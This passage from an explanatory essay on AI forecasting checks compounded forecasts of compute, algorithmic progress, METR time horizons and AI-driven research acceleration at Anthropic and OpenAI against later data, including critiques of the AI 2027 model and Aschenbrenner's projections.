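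titotal's main objection is that the date of this infinity depends only on T₀ and α, and not on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user reduced the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The forecasters had also fixed α at 10 percent without allowing for uncertainty. titotal fitted METR's data equally well with two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

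The model then adds AI's help with research, which speeds up even the curve labelled exponential. titotal applied this part of the model to past years and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the actual speed-up from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent.

The forecasters preferred another version, which starts when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their write-up fits a curve to past scores to predict when this will happen, but titotal found that the code uses dates the forecasters chose themselves. Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, replied that the curve had informed those choices. After AI reaches the RE-Bench milestone, the model extends time horizons again and adds estimates for the remaining obstacles. In Lifland's simulation, removing AI's help with research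 delayed the median date by four years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this feedback, which the forecasters had barely tested against past data.

Lifland accepted some of the criticism. He agreed that a widely shared chart did not represent the model and that one argument for faster-than-exponential growth should be removed. His May 2025 revision allowed for uncertainty in α, treated research speed-ups in more detail and moved the median date in his preferred version to 2030. It also gave about a 90 percent chance that growth would become faster than exponential at some point. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

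METR's later data are compatible with the curve but do not confirm it. Without the extra research speed-ups, the curve implies that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months on average between spring 2025 and November 2026, the same as METR's latest estimate. But that estimate uses 50 percent horizons and newer tasks, and a plain exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time would match it equally well.

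### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

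The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

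If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through both training compute and software, so if software normally supplies half to two-thirds of that growth, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. With a Cobb-Douglas function and equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the increase in labour has to be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software, which implies 4 to 9 times for labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she guesses that the labour increase is now about tenfold.

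Bottlenecks would make the required increase even larger. At an elasticity of 0.71, making software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast requires 11 to 22 times as much labour. At 0.5, no amount of labour is enough, because the speedup cannot exceed 2×. Cotra's reading of the METR result is therefore evidence against the tightest limits on AI research, if equal weights are roughly right. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the speedup requires only about three times as much labour by the same Cobb-Douglas reasoning.

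Cotra points out that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, close to her estimate of 10, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. When OpenAI surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If the remaining 60 percent with agents could do as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply labour by only about 1.7. This was a hypothetical question at a different company, but the gap between 1.7 and 10 is too large for either figure to be a reliable input to a forecast.

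The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that the working time of OpenAI's agents rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. It also says that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the capabilities index since August 2025, while Epoch AI's figure for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The periods and models differ, but OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, a much smaller change than METR found at Anthropic.

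Uneven automation may explain part of this. From August to October 2026, agents succeeded on 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis and 43 percent of building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, as Amdahl's law implies. It also expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

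Zvi Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and both he and Cotra note that a simple extrapolation would bring fully automated AI research or superintelligence within about a year. That extrapolation holds only if the acceleration keeps growing. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's contribution to research labour has to keep rising just to maintain the present pace, because the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before and each new improvement takes more work to find.

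## How earlier compounded forecasts of AI turned out

Compounded forecasts turn out too high when bottlenecks slow growth and too low when feedback speeds it up. Forecasters have been extrapolating AI's growth rates since at least 2018, so we can now check many of their forecasts. The earliest well-known trend projected much faster growth than occurred, while most later forecasts have been too slow.

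### OpenAI's 2018 compute trend

In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It estimated the compute of well-known systems to within a factor of two or three, either by counting operations or by using the number of chips and the training time. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. A doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI described the trend as roughly tenfold growth a year, though doubling every 3.4 months gives 11.5-fold growth.

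OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but it saw reasons to expect several more years. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away. But at tenfold growth a year, $5 million becomes $1 trillion in 5.3 years. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such experiments would quickly become unaffordable.

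The trend ended around the time OpenAI published it. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ operations, only twice as many as AlphaGo Zero. Yet in a 2022 study, also called *AI and Compute*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology still started from the 3.4-month doubling and asked how long it could continue.

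Training compute could not keep growing tenfold a year because it would have required too much spending. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train. Five years of tenfold annual growth from there would bring a single training run to $460 billion in 2025, or about $86 billion if compute per dollar improved 1.4× a year. Training costs have grown about 3.5× a year, which gives $2.4 billion for 2025 from the same starting point.

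OpenAI's trend also implied a hundredfold increase in compute every 23 months. GPT-4 came out nearly five and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used roughly 140 times as much compute. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the trend implied a 170 million-fold increase over AlphaGo Zero, but Grok 4 used about 3,300 times as much compute. Actual growth therefore averaged 2.8× a year over the whole period, including the flat years. Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at 5× a year, which is still very fast but less than half OpenAI's 2018 rate.

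### The 2020 LessWrong forecast

In 2020, a forecaster on the forum LessWrong predicted how much more effective compute a leading system would have in 2030 than in 2020 by multiplying gains in algorithms, budgets and hardware. The forecaster saw that budgets could not keep growing at OpenAI's rate, and so estimated them separately.

| Component | Forecast gain, 2020 to 2030 | Implied growth per year | Measured growth per year |
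|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100× to 1,000× | 1.6× to 2.0× | Probably 2× to 50× |
| Budgets | 1,000× to 10,000× | 2.0× to 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Hardware | 8× to 13× | 1.23× to 1.29× | About 1.4× |
| Product | 800,000× to 130 million× | 3.9× to 6.5× | 10× to 250× |

The hardware forecast, at 23 to 29 percent a year, is close to the worked example of 25 percent. Its upper end came from a remark by the chip engineer Jim Keller that transistors were shrinking to 0.6 of their previous size with each new generation, about every two years. Five generations, or about a decade, give a 12.8-fold gain. Compute per dollar has improved faster, at about 1.4× a year, which would give 29× over the decade.

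The forecaster expected the largest training runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030. This estimate started from Alphabet's research and development spending, which the forecaster extrapolated from $26 billion in 2019 to just under $60 billion in 2030. Markets that AI might take over, such as the $43 billion translation industry, could justify such a cost. A budget of $1 billion to $10 billion is about 220× to 2,200× GPT-3's $4.6 million, but the forecaster miscalculated the increase as 1,000× to 10,000×. Correcting this error lowers the combined forecast to between 170,000× and 28 million×.

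Training compute, which combines budgets and hardware, is the easiest part of the forecast to check. Multiplying the forecaster's figures for the two gives growth of 8,000× to 130,000× by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000× since 2020, so it reached the forecast range about four years early. At 5× a year, it would pass the top of the range in 2028. Even if growth slowed to 2.5× a year now, total growth since 2020 would be around 390,000× by the end of 2030.

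The growth multiple here also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's 10,000× figure comes from a trend through the five largest models at each date, and GPT-3 was well above that trend in 2020. Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, used only about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3. If the trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest run now uses about 13,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, but no company has disclosed a run that large.

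The forecaster correctly predicted that most of the growth in compute would come from larger budgets. On a logarithmic scale, budgets accounted for 77 or 78 percent of the forecast growth, and higher spending has accounted for about 78 percent of the actual growth. The forecast pace was too slow mainly because the forecaster used one company's research budget to judge what was affordable. Anthropic, which did not exist in 2020, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

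The forecast for algorithmic progress is much harder to score. The forecaster relied on an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Extending that trend for a decade gave a gain of about 160×, which the forecaster widened to between 100× and 1,000×. Commenters objected at the time that a solved task takes less compute to repeat because researchers already know what a good solution looks like, and that such savings may not help with new tasks. The forecaster later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress.

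Estimates for language models mostly suggest that the original figure was too low. But over six years, software would have become 64 times as efficient at 2× a year and a million times as efficient at 10× a year. Training a 2020 design with 2020 data at today's scale and comparing it with a current model would test this directly, but it would be enormously expensive. Without such a test, the total could be anywhere from just below the forecast range for 2030 to far above it.

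Another 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors* report, predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by estimating how much compute it would require and how quickly developers would get access to that much. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the premises were impressively accurate but the predicted date was about twenty years too late. That error is measured against what forecasters now expect, not an observed arrival date. Even so, an accurate compute forecast can't reliably predict when a capability will arrive if the estimate of how much compute it requires is wrong.

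### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. Together, these rates give a gain of 4.8 orders of magnitude from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. His best guess was about five, a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute, with a range of three to six.

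He left a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", out of this total. It covers techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and longer inputs, which let models make better use of abilities they already have. He thought these gains were roughly as large as the others but hard to express on the same scale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his predictions up to May 2026, lists unhobbling among the factors behind the five orders of magnitude, but in his original forecast all five come from compute and algorithms alone.

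Aschenbrenner's compute forecast has held up well so far. GPT-4's training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and his growth rate implied a run about 15 times as large by July 2025. Grok 4's was about 25 times as large, or 12 to 62 times as large across the range he gave for GPT-4's compute. He also considered a hundredfold increase by the end of 2027 very likely. If Epoch AI's trend has continued, the largest runs have already passed that level.

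How accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on when it is checked, as Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest computing clusters shows. In a later chapter, he expected them to grow from about 100,000 H100-class chips in 2024 to a million in 2026, drawing a gigawatt. By mid-2025 his trend implied about 300,000 chips, but the largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000, so the forecast looked two to three times too high. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the computing capacity of the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than he had forecast. Companies add capacity in large steps, so the result can change quickly, and the 2026 figure covers a whole site, which may not all serve a single training run.

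He underestimated investment in AI and overestimated revenue from it. He expected worldwide investment in AI computing to reach about $500 billion in 2026, but capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. He also expected a leading company's annualised AI revenue to reach $100 billion by mid-2026, but Anthropic's was $30 billion at the end of March.

Software progress of 3.2× a year falls within current estimates, but their range is too wide to confirm it. OpenAI's data on pretraining loss offer an indirect test of whether effective compute has grown steadily. Under the 2020 scaling law, tenfold annual growth in effective compute should lower the loss by about 11 percent a year. Lines fitted by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham imply that the loss fell by about 2 percent a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of nearly 20 percent a year since. The test is rough, because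 the law describes loss on different text and the data come from one company, but the abrupt change is hard to reconcile with steady growth.

Models still became far more useful during the slow period, and much of the improvement came from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's skill at step-by-step reasoning led the company to develop that ability deliberately and create its reasoning models. Three months before the first one came out, Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, correct their errors and work on longer problems. He was right about rapid progress, but for a time more of it came from unhobbling, which he left out of his total, than from steadily better base models.

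His main prediction was that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That deadline has not passed. In November 2026, OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

### METR's seven-month doubling

In March 2025, METR estimated that AI models' task time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the best model's horizon was around 50 minutes. With that rounded up to one hour, the trend implied about seven hours by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, nearly four times the projection. The trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

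METR chose an exponential after comparing several curves, and reported that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which grows even faster. But the original paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. A doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America attributes to the original chart, would have given 32 hours by November 2026, close to the actual result. The forecast was therefore too low largely because it gave equal weight to the slower early years.

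The 7-hour and 27-hour figures are not strictly comparable because METR changed the tasks twice. The original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228 tasks, including 31 long ones, but had measured human completion times for only five of those 31. The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

| Date | Model | Trend from one hour in March 2025 | METR's estimate | Tasks |
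|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours | Original |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours | Original |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 hours | About 12 hours | Expanded |
| November 2026 | Best public models | 7.2 hours | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

The best models were already ahead of the trend on the original tasks, although the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 included the forecast. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the low end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the forecast, so the new tasks cannot explain the whole difference.

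Errors in the human completion times probably can't explain the excess over the trend either. METR (2026) estimated in March that such errors might make the best models' 50 percent horizons about 30 percent too long, and it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Those figures apply to the older tasks, where the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. But even a 60 percent reduction would leave a horizon of about 11 hours, 50 percent longer than the trend implied.

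Comparing levels across suites is still a poor way to calculate a growth rate. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, which would mean progress had returned to the old trend. Starting from 5.3 hours instead gives just under four months, close to METR's current estimate of 3.6 months.

Cotra's own prediction shows how a noisy result can mislead a forecaster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls that her median forecast in January 2026 for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. After the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she concluded in March that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. At the current pace, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of the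 year, above her median but below her 80th percentile.

METR's trend underestimated progress on self-contained tests but probably overestimated it on real research, although METR warns against reading the trend as a forecast about ordinary work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on research tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent of the time on those of four to eight. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, well below the trend's seven. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's staff know the work, while METR times newcomers.

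### Which components forecasters got right

Of the components that can be checked, forecasters have been most accurate on hardware and least accurate on spending. The 2020 forecast underestimated hardware growth by about 10 to 20 percentage points a year, or a factor of two to four over a decade. OpenAI's trend required spending to grow much faster than it did, and forecasters who allowed for the cost then underestimated how much companies would spend. Past growth is a weaker guide for spending than for chip performance, because spending depends on what investors and executives decide. Errors about spending also matter most, because spending has supplied most of the growth in training compute.

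Forecasts of capability have often been too low as well. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a test of high-school competition problems on which the best models scored about 5 percent when it came out in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that August what the best score would be in June 2022, and the result, about 50 percent, was far above even the top of their range. He chose the example to argue against sceptics, but more recent forecasters have made similar errors. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about twofold. (Some reasonable analyses of the same data give as little as 1.1, so Greenblatt may yet prove right.)

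These cases are too few, and too closely related, to show that compounded forecasts are generally too low. Since 2020, the same investment boom has raised training budgets, cluster sizes and capital spending, so a forecaster who underestimated the boom would have underestimated all three. A fall in investment would make forecasts more likely to be too high, as happened with OpenAI's trend when spending failed to keep up. The larger forecasts have also not reached their end dates. David Sacks's forecast of a million-fold gain, for example, runs until 2029.
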